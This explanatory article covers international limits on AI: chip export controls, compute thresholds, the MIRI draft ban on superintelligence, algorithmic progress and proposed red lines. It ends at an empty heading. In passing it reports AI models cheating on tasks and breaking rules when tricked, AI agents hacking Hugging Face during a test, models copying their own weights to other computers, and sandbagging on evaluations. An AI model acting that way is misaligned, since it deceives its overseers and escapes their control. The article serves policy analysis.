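# International limits on AI: banning development, restricting capabilities, or controlling chips, models and know-how

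## What can an international rule on AI restrict?

International limits on artificial intelligence are rules by which several states restrict how far AI develops, what people may do with it, or who can obtain what is needed to make it. Some would be treaties, and others are national laws that governments coordinate. The dangers they address range from weapons that select their own targets, to models that help someone design a pathogen or break into a network, to systems so capable that their makers could lose control of them.

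An *outright ban* forbids developing AI beyond a stated point, whatever the purpose. So far, such bans exist mainly in drafts such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. A *capability limit* forbids or restricts something an AI system can do, or something people use it to do, such as choosing human targets. Talks on autonomous weapons have pursued this kind of limit. In November 2026 they ended in a two-year mandate to develop an instrument that may or may not be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). *Component control* restricts the physical inputs AI requires, chiefly advanced chips and the machines that make them. The United States has restricted exports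 of both to China since October 2022. Governments can try to control models and expertise in the same way, but these are much harder to stop at a border.

### From the chip factory to the user

Building an AI system today starts with chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a supply chain in which a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Component control applies first at this stage, when chips leave the factory and when they cross a border.

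Buyers then install the chips by the thousand in data centres and wire them together into clusters that work as a single machine. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count capacity in H100-equivalents. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can do as much computing as 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whatever hardware it holds. A component rule can still apply after the chips are installed, for instance by requiring operators to report what they own.

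In a training run, the cluster processes a huge body of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives an early example, the US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in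 a million seconds, or just under twelve days, but real clusters run below their peak speed and would take somewhat longer. Most proposals for an outright ban would forbid training runs above a threshold.

Training produces a file containing the model weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. He also says a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) to train but only a few to run. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the file. Weights can also be leaked. Meta tried to limit access to its language model LLaMA, but someone leaked it on the message board 4chan.

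Model weights are a form of *intangible technology*, as are software, technical data and expertise. All of these can cross a border without a physical shipment. An engineer exports intangible technology by emailing a design file abroad or coaching a foreign team over a video call. Rules on intangible technology are meant to restrict the transfer of files and knowledge, as component control restricts the transfer of chips.

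In the next stage, deployment, the developer or anyone else with the weights runs copies of the model and builds products around them. Producing a single answer, called an inference, takes far less computation than a training run, but models produce so many answers that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimates most AI computation already went to inference in 2024. People then use the products, and the same model may both draft a tenancy letter and search for software flaws. Capability limits apply mostly to deployment and use, but they can also cover earlier stages. For example, a rule against weapons that choose human targets might forbid firing, selling or building them. Capability limits also have to account for changes to finished models, because fine-tuning, a modest amount of further training, can adapt a model to a new task without repeating the expensive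 first run.

### How a rule comes to bind states

Much of the existing law concerns *dual-use* items, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a military laboratory might want many H100 chips, but universities also use them. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, mentions several American universities that hold 100 to 300 each for academic research.

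The usual instrument for such items is the *export control*, a national rule that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. The American chip rules of 2022 are export controls and are not based on a treaty. States that make the same technology may form a *supplier group* and align their lists. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counts four such groups: the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons. According to SIPRI, their lists are politically rather than legally binding, and each member applies them through its own law.

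The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so any participating state can block a proposal. The same rule governs the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. The CCW has 128 members, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) notes that any one of them can block a text.

A treaty must go through further steps after negotiators agree on its wording. In most large treaties, a government's signature does not yet bind it, although a signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. *Ratification* is when a state later accepts the treaty as binding, often after a vote in its parliament. *Entry into force* is when the treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it, commonly once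 a fixed number have done so. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights shows how long these steps can take. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Two years later, only the European Union had deposited one, and the convention was not in force, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

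### Four kinds of arms control and two tests

The history of arms control offers a way to sort proposals for restricting AI. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre divide arms control by the point in a weapon's life at which it applies. An agreement can deny access to the technology behind a weapon, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. It can leave the technology available but forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon, as the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions do. It can allow the weapon but limit how many each side has, as the New START treaty between the United States and Russia did. Or it can govern only use in war, as maritime law did when it required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship.

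Controls on components, weights and know-how are forms of denial of access. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI chips to fissile material for nuclear weapons and precursor chemicals for chemical weapons. An outright ban is a prohibition on development, though a far wider one than any in the historical list. The mine ban removes one weapon, while a ban on AI above a threshold would also rule out any uses it might have had in medicine or industry. Capability limits can be prohibitions on development or limits on use, depending on how negotiators draft them. Limits on numbers have no close match in AI. Although a ceiling on training computation is a number, it restricts the size of a single run, so a state that stays below it can make as many models and run as many copies as it likes.

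Lamberth and Scharre argue that whether any such agreement works depends on whether states find restraint desirable and whether it is feasible. In judging desirability, states weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which covers needless suffering, indiscriminate effects and the risk of destabilising relations between states. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, yet states have largely given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are so much more useful. States hold back largely because they fear that their adversaries will respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 by the political scientist James Morrow, who found that restraint by one side alone is rare.

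Feasibility has four parts:

- States must be clear about what the rule forbids. The ban on blinding lasers turns on what the designer intended the weapon to do and sets no technical limit on the beam, so it has not aged as lasers improved.
- They must be able to comply. Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War, until German aircraft strayed off target and hit central London in August 1940.
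- They must be able to verify that others comply, through inspectors or their own intelligence.
- The fewer states an agreement needs, the better its chances. Cold War treaties could begin with two.

On this reading, whether a rule is legally binding matters surprisingly little. Armies broke binding rules on gas in the First World War, while the informal Missile Technology Control Regime has had some success. This judgement rests on historical cases, and CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), the think-tank report on which the article is based, acknowledges that success is usually a matter of degree. Still, the cases suggest that ratification is a poor guide to whether a limit on AI would hold.

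AI does badly on several of these points. Many armed forces expect it to change warfare, which makes it more valuable to them before anyone knows what it can do. The term is loosely defined, and Lamberth and Scharre compare a pledge of "No AI" to nineteenth-century states promising not to industrialise. An autonomous weapon may look exactly like one that a person steers, and its owner can change the software after an inspection. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a total ban on military AI is unachievable but that limits on particular applications may be possible.

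Their view of denial is more mixed. They doubt that states could "bottle up" a technology as widespread as AI, but they recommend controlling access to large-scale computing because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together hold about 90 percent of the market for chip-making equipment. The two positions are compatible if one distinguishes AI in general, which is widespread, from the most advanced models, which still require scarce hardware. Supporters of an outright ban would also dispute the result of the desirability test, because a system that would endanger the state that builds it as much as anyone else has little military value to weigh against the harm.

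### Near the harm or near the inputs

An international rule on AI can apply at any point between the inputs, such as chips, and the harm AI might cause. A rule near the harm, such as a ban on weapons that hunt people, is easier to justify because it forbids little beyond what people fear. A rule near the inputs may be easier to check, but it also restricts people who are doing nothing dangerous. This tradeoff is plausible and some evidence supports it, but nobody has tested it on an international agreement about AI.

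Arms control treaties have sometimes restricted more than the weapons of concern because a broader rule was easier to verify. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, including conventional ones, because inspectors could see a missile from outside but not its warhead. Lamberth and Scharre suggest the same approach to swarms of small anti-personnel drones. They propose banning all weaponised small drones, since inspectors cannot easily tell the intelligent ones from the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI development. It says that international rules would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but calls this intractable while people understand the dangers so poorly, and settles for checking that chips are not running large training jobs. Computation can at least be measured in units, but *AI Researchers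 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no consensus on how to define, measure or verify the military capabilities that a treaty would prohibit.

International rules on AI can also restrict harmless activity, and how much they do depends on the drafting. SIPRI warns that export controls covering every widely applicable model and data set would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. A high threshold would exempt most people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for example, considers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, which would not affect a university with 200 H100s. Developers above the threshold would still be restricted, and everyone who might have benefited from their models would lose those benefits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives this loss as the reason why most proposals foresee an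 end to the restrictions.

The other half of the claim, that inputs are easier to check, holds best for chips. Weights and research ideas are also inputs, but they are about as hard to see as anything in the chain. Some behaviour at the far end of the chain is quite visible, such as how an uncrewed warship manoeuvres near other vessels. Ease of inspection may therefore depend more on whether something is physical and bulky than on how early it comes in the chain. Even for chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises policies that rely on hardware controls for assuming, without demonstrating, that those controls are technically feasible.

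Restricting an input may not restrict the harm. A cap on training computation does not halt progress, because better data and algorithms keep improving what developers can do under it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that the 2025 draft on superintelligence therefore controls chips and also restricts research that would let developers do more with the same chips. The research restrictions require governments to check what scientists are working on, which is much harder than counting hardware.

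## What would a ban on AI development have to prohibit?

A ban on superintelligence needs a test that officials can apply before superintelligence exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector cannot check a training run against that definition. Aaron Scher and his three co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prefer to limit AI by what the finished system can do, but they accept that nobody can reliably predict this before training. Their draft therefore restricts things that governments have some hope of observing: how much computation a training run uses, where the chips are, and what AI researchers work on.

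MIRI published the draft in November 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. The authors offer it as an example of what governments could sign if they came to share the authors' fears, and they call its numbers best guesses.

### What the MIRI draft forbids

The first article commits each party not to develop superintelligence and not to permit work that materially advances toward it. Later articles put numbers on this commitment:

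- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval. The developer reports its code, its data and an estimate of the computation, and inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing, at the site, before the run starts.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
- Post-training, which means further training of an existing model, may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.
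- Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors can visit.

The main limit is below the amount of compute developers have already used to train models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the proposed maximum. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from May 2026, notes that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because they expect that by the time a treaty enters into force, a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a better model than it would today. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels.

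The limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP each, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from running those models but may be able to prevent substantial improvements to them, since these also take many chips.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the cluster limit would affect few private individuals. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. The American universities that hold 100 to 300 H100s each would be far above the limit. They could still own their chips but might have to move them into a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

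An executive council, made up at first of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the system day to day. Two members can reach consensus much more easily than 128. But the council must also approve short-notice inspections of suspicious sites by consensus, so under the draft's wording either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Each could still rely on its own intelligence agencies.

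Under the draft, parties would first respond to violations with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could take *protective actions*, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. States outside the agreement could also be targets. Parties promise not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation, but a nuclear-armed state would be unlikely to keep that promise after an air strike on its own soil. A party may leave with twelve months' notice, but during that time it must give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond any withdrawal clause they found in earlier treaties.

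### The compute cap of 2023

Two years before the MIRI draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a moratorium on AI above the same threshold, 10^24 FLOP. Above a lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safety regulations. The treaty would enter into force sixty days after a second state ratified it.

Miotti's cap was stricter about existing models than the MIRI draft. It prohibited possession and use as well as development, so a state that ratified it would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which had come out earlier that year. The MIRI draft lets people keep using models trained before the agreement, which makes it easier to join but leaves more capable systems in circulation.

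The treaties also differ in how they deal with technical progress. Miotti expected dangerous AI to require less computation over time, and his treaty provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. It has no article restricting research, and it leaves verification largely to an agency that the parties would promise to negotiate. MIRI's draft also allows its thresholds to change, but it is meant to slow the progress that makes those changes necessary.

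### How long sixteen chips would take

The cluster limit and the training limits are meant to work together, so that even someone with the largest cluster that escapes monitoring would find it hard to break the training limits.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. Real clusters run below their peak speed, so assume that these chips achieve half of it. Sixteen of them then deliver:

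16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and 10^24 FLOP takes about four years. Scher and colleagues get half these times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast.

On either assumption, the owner of sixteen hidden chips could carry out a run that is supposed to need approval. A prohibited run would take so long that most people would not attempt it. Newer chips do not change this result, because the limit is set in H100-equivalents. Distributed training, in which several clusters in different places work on one model, could change it. Ten hidden clusters of sixteen H100s each could reach 10^24 FLOP in under five months if they cooperated without losing speed. Barnett suggests that governments might respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters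 or lowering the permitted size, but a lower limit would make monitoring more intrusive.

In a large data centre with 100,000 H100s, a developer would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours under the same assumptions. Occasional visits would be useless, so the draft requires continuous monitoring. With that much computing power, a state that openly broke the agreement could also move fast. Scher and colleagues considered having governments dismantle the chips and the factories that make them, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would no longer be able to use existing AI, and because they believe monitoring can work.

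### Why a fixed threshold erodes

AI can keep improving under a limit of 10^24 FLOP because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation (*algorithmic progress*). If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, a model that takes C FLOP today will fit under a threshold of T FLOP after log(C/T) / log(g) years. For example, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today will fit under a threshold of 10^24 after 2.1 years if the computation needed falls threefold each year, or after 1.3 years if it falls sixfold.

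The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who examined language models from 2012 to 2023. A newer method points to a faster rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that each model m has a single capability C_m, that each test b has a difficulty D_b, and that the score follows from the gap between them:

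score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise on that test. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50 percent. Because old and new models are on one scale, researchers can compare how much computation each needed to reach the same level. Ho and colleagues describe the resulting estimates of algorithmic progress as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The sixfold rate, twice the 2024 figure, shows the effect of a somewhat higher estimate.

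MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and measures how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that others have already reached. The author drew a line through the models that used computation most efficiently and found that the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. The table applies the formula to each rate, and its last column shows when a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP could be trained with 10^22, an amount that needs no approval and would take sixteen H100s two weeks.

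| Yearly fall in computation needed | Origin of the rate | From 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | From 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | Illustration | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, low end | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, high end | 7 months | 1.1 years |

These rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that almost all the evidence points to a fall of several times a year, perhaps ten times or more, but that some estimates could change nearly tenfold under looser statistical assumptions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's post accepted that the cost of reaching a given test score may have fallen 16 to 26 times a year, but thought that this overstated algorithmic progress. Even the slowest rate in the table is a serious problem for a treaty.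 In a worked example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which assumes a rate of three times a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Treaty officials could anticipate a steady decline and adjust the threshold, but they might have no warning of another jump as large as the transformer.

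Some evidence suggests that a cap on training compute would slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it estimates, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move from an older type of network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both depend on scale, so part of the apparent progress in algorithms may be a result of larger training runs. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article published by Epoch AI, reports that the largest advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. Researchers under a cap could not test their ideas at that scale. However, this is an inference from past progress, and researchers could still run many useful experiments below 10^24 FLOP.

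Developers can also get around a training limit without a better algorithm, by using *distillation*. They have a strong model answer a very large number of questions and then train a second model on the answers. The second model gains some of the first one's ability with much less computation than the first took to train. The MIRI draft defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so producing the answers does not appear to count toward the limit. Inspectors would see the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP and could refuse permission. Nobody would check smaller runs, and developers could get the answers for them from the strong models that remain in use.

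A limit on training would also not cover extra computation at run time. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they can often solve harder problems if they run for longer. Barnett concludes that if this extra computation made existing models dangerous, governments might have to monitor the use of models as well as their training. That would be easier if dangerous uses required a very large number of chips, because governments would already be monitoring large clusters.

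This is why the draft also restricts research on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, techniques for distributed training, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would decide which of this work governments must monitor and which they must ban. Parties could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. Developers who train above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques from an approved list. Barnett expects that holding AI back for more than a few months would require some limits on research.

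Even with research restrictions, the threshold would probably have to be lowered from time to time. The head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. The two countries would have to keep agreeing on stricter limits for as long as the treaty lasted. If they disagreed, the old threshold would stay in place but become less effective.

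### The case for a ban

The argument for a ban starts from the poor state of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from rules engineers write, and nobody can read the billions of resulting weights well enough to predict how the model will act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still cannot stop their models from cheating on tasks or from breaking rules when users trick them. They expect a superintelligence to be much harder to control, and a single failure might leave nobody able to correct it.

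As evidence that others share their concern, Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey measures opinion, and there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate an actual frequency. But the argument does not depend on the exact number. Scher and colleagues observe that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Someone who considers a 10 percent risk plausible will find a ban much easier to justify than someone who thinks the scenario fanciful.

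To be safe, a ban would also have to stop development well before models become dangerous, because nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce a dangerous one. A finished model is much harder to contain than an unfinished one. It runs on far fewer chips than its training took, and, as Barnett points out, a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett's argument also covers models that are harmless in themselves but could automate AI research, because they might find better algorithms without any large training run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable of this. Their decision to leave those models in use depends on that judgement, which may not hold for newer models.

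Some people accept much of this but prefer a less drastic policy. One proposal is to pause only briefly and let AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be good enough at it, and that more capable ones may not be trustworthy. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but want an agreement that can last for decades if the problem proves difficult. Another proposal is to rely on better defences against misuse. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can always keep up, and cite biological weapons as a possible case where attack is much cheaper than protection.

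### Objections and replies

A ban would deprive people of any benefits that better AI might have brought. Scher and colleagues reply that existing models would remain available and that the technical body could exempt projects such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the main threshold. This would reduce the loss but not remove it. They also write that recent progress has come mainly from more computation, and the draft would halt the growth in computation for general-purpose models. Either the United States or China could also veto an exemption.

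Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead under a ban, but they consider that lead short. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates date from 2025 and rest on comparisons between models, so they may change with each major release. Scher and colleagues conclude that a unilateral pause achieves little and that any halt must be global. Even so, MIRI recognises in a separate reply to critics that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could succeed before others intervened.

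An authoritarian government could misuse the systems that enforce a ban, because officials would know where the chips are, monitor what people train on them, keep track of scientists and punish some kinds of publication. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people with unrivalled power. They also propose safeguards, including narrow legal powers and control by several states. Their comparison is only persuasive to people who think superintelligence is both possible and fairly near, since anyone else would be accepting certain surveillance in return for a speculative benefit.

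States that stay outside a ban could continue developing AI. MIRI acknowledges that these states might also attract researchers who want to escape the restrictions, and that their companies could undercut those of member states. Its answer relies on the narrow supply chain for advanced chips. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. Members would get shared computing and technical help, while outsiders would face sanctions and import bans. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips and has an uncertain diplomatic status, could accept inspections without being a party to the agreement, as it already does under the nuclear non-proliferation system.

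The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than this suggests. Sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme, and India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the commentary on the draft agreement. MIRI still presents the treatment of North Korea as an example of how states can respond to a country that defies a worldwide norm. The world has so far survived these failures, but on MIRI's premises it might not survive one superintelligence, so a ban would have to work better than the nuclear regime that inspired it. The argument that it could depends on chips remaining scarce and necessary.

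Finally, governments may not want a ban. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to one. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. The two countries would then notify each other of large training runs and test verification methods before negotiating binding limits. MIRI adds that political will often appears suddenly, for instance after a near miss.

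### Support and opposition in late 2026

An incident of roughly that kind occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the reaction at the UN General Assembly that September. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of the technology. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These proposals would slow or supervise development but not ban it outright.

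Campaigners went further. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, TIME, 2026) urged states to act now instead of waiting for another warning. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. For other AI, he favoured licences before development and release, and legal liability for companies and their executives. The halt he proposed is narrower than the one in MIRI's draft, which would stop any training run above its threshold, whatever the developer's aim.

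At the same General Assembly, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His opposition matters more to the MIRI draft than most other leaders' would, because the United States is one of the two countries whose consent the draft requires for almost every decision.

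## Can a treaty define and forbid a particular AI capability?

A government that rejects a ban on advanced AI might still agree that AI should never do certain things, such as order a nuclear strike. Campaigners and diplomats call such limits *red lines*. These limits leave most AI unrestricted, but negotiators have to describe what they are forbidding, and "capability" can mean several things.

### A use, a function or an ability

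A treaty could forbid governments to use AI in cyberattacks on hospitals, which would be a rule about a *use*. It could forbid companies to sell software designed to break into networks by itself, which would be a rule about a *function* built into a product. Or it could forbid general models that can carry out a network attack unaided, even if nobody intends them to, which would be a rule about a *measured ability*.

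A rule about a use describes something that a person or government does. For example, the rule that AI may not order a nuclear launch fits in one sentence and applies equally to a simple program and to a superintelligence, so technical progress does not make it obsolete. Checking compliance is much harder than writing the rule, because, as CNAS points out, an adversary probably could not observe what role AI plays inside a country's nuclear command.

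Negotiators writing a rule about a function must also say which products it covers. A weapon might select human targets only in one mode, or only until an operator intervenes, and states have argued for years about which weapons to call autonomous. A very exact technical description can leave gaps. In 1899, delegates at The Hague banned projectiles filled with poison gas but overlooked gas in canisters, and Germany exploited the gap early in the First World War. A rule about a weapon's purpose, like the ban on blinding lasers, stays effective longer. Negotiators can write this kind of rule for a function because designers usually have a purpose and leave evidence of it in specifications and contracts.

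A general AI model may have abilities that its developer didn't intend, so a treaty can't rely on purpose to define the ones it forbids. Negotiators instead have to choose a test, the conditions for running it, and a score that no model may exceed. Because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, a developer could break the rule without knowing it.

CNAS also finds that states have kept to simple, complete bans on a weapon better than to rules that allow it in some circumstances. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions look simple because their drafters put the complicated parts into the definitions. Those weapons already existed, so the drafters knew what they were defining. Negotiators restricting future AI models would have to write equally detailed definitions before the models exist.

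### What the proposed red lines would measure

Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. The signatories ask governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, although under the organisers' suggested timetable, negotiations on a binding treaty would only have started by then. The statement does not specify the lines, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted at the time. The organisers offer examples separately, without endorsing any of them, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They also propose no tests, so readers have to infer from the wording what an inspector would measure.

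For nuclear command, inspectors could study the chain of command instead of testing a model. They would check whether a launch order can go out without a human decision, and perhaps whether the person deciding has enough time and independent information to refuse. The American and Chinese leaders accepted the principle of human control over the launch decision in 2024. Other uses of AI in nuclear operations are harder to define. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, the Arms Control Association warns of errors from flawed language models, data corrupted by an adversary, and new openings for hackers. It adds that the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems, so a cyberattack on the conventional side might look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. A rule that covered only the launch decision would not address these risks. The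 Elders, a group of former political leaders, want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, which would cover more but would require negotiators to agree on what is reckless.

Another candidate is self-replication. The organisers of the Call suggest prohibiting systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, also lists "Autonomous Replication or Improvement" first. To test for replication, inspectors could put a model in a sealed network and measure whether it can obtain its own weights, get into other computers, start a working copy there and keep it running. Many of these steps are ordinary system administration, and customers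 want AI assistants that can copy files and rent servers. The test would therefore have to show that the model can replicate against resistance, and the treaty would have to specify how much resistance. The organisers cite expert forecasts from Google DeepMind's 2024 safety evaluations that AI might be able to spread itself across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median date of 2027.

Self-improvement overlaps with automated AI research, so a test could measure the longest research project that a model completes without help, or how much faster a laboratory works with the model than without it. The Elders propose that nobody should start fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it. Inspectors would examine the developer's controls instead of the model's abilities. However, a laboratory might escape the rule by having an employee approve each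 step, since the process would no longer be fully automated.

For biological weapons, the relevant quantity is *uplift*, the difference a model makes to what someone can achieve. Researchers could give the same laboratory task to two groups of people with little training, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. They could not ethically use a dangerous pathogen, so they would have to use a harmless substitute and judge how well success with it predicts success with the real pathogen. The organisers' example would prohibit the deployment of systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction, but even a good chemistry tutor does that to a small degree. A treaty would need to specify a minimum amount of uplift and a baseline to measure it from, and the baseline would change whenever other tools improved.

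The organisers are most specific about cyberattacks. They list helping novices run mass campaigns to trick people out of their passwords, attacking well-defended critical infrastructure from start to finish without human help, and finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Testers could build a replica of a power company's network and count how many stages of an attack a model completes alone. But whether a model meets the last description also depends on how fast defenders patch, so an unchanged model could go from lawful to unlawful if software companies became slower at fixing flaws.

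AI companies already use limits of this kind in their own safety policies. The organisers quote OpenAI's commitment to halt further development of a model whose cyber ability exceeds a critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But each company writes its own definitions, and the organisers accept that a treaty would have to harmonise and strengthen them.

All tests of ability are vulnerable to *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Transformer reports that a 2024 statement, which many signatories of the Call had also signed, proposed banning sandbagging itself. Such a ban would protect the other tests, but a tester who sees a low score would still have to find out whether the model could have done better.

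### One model, two scores

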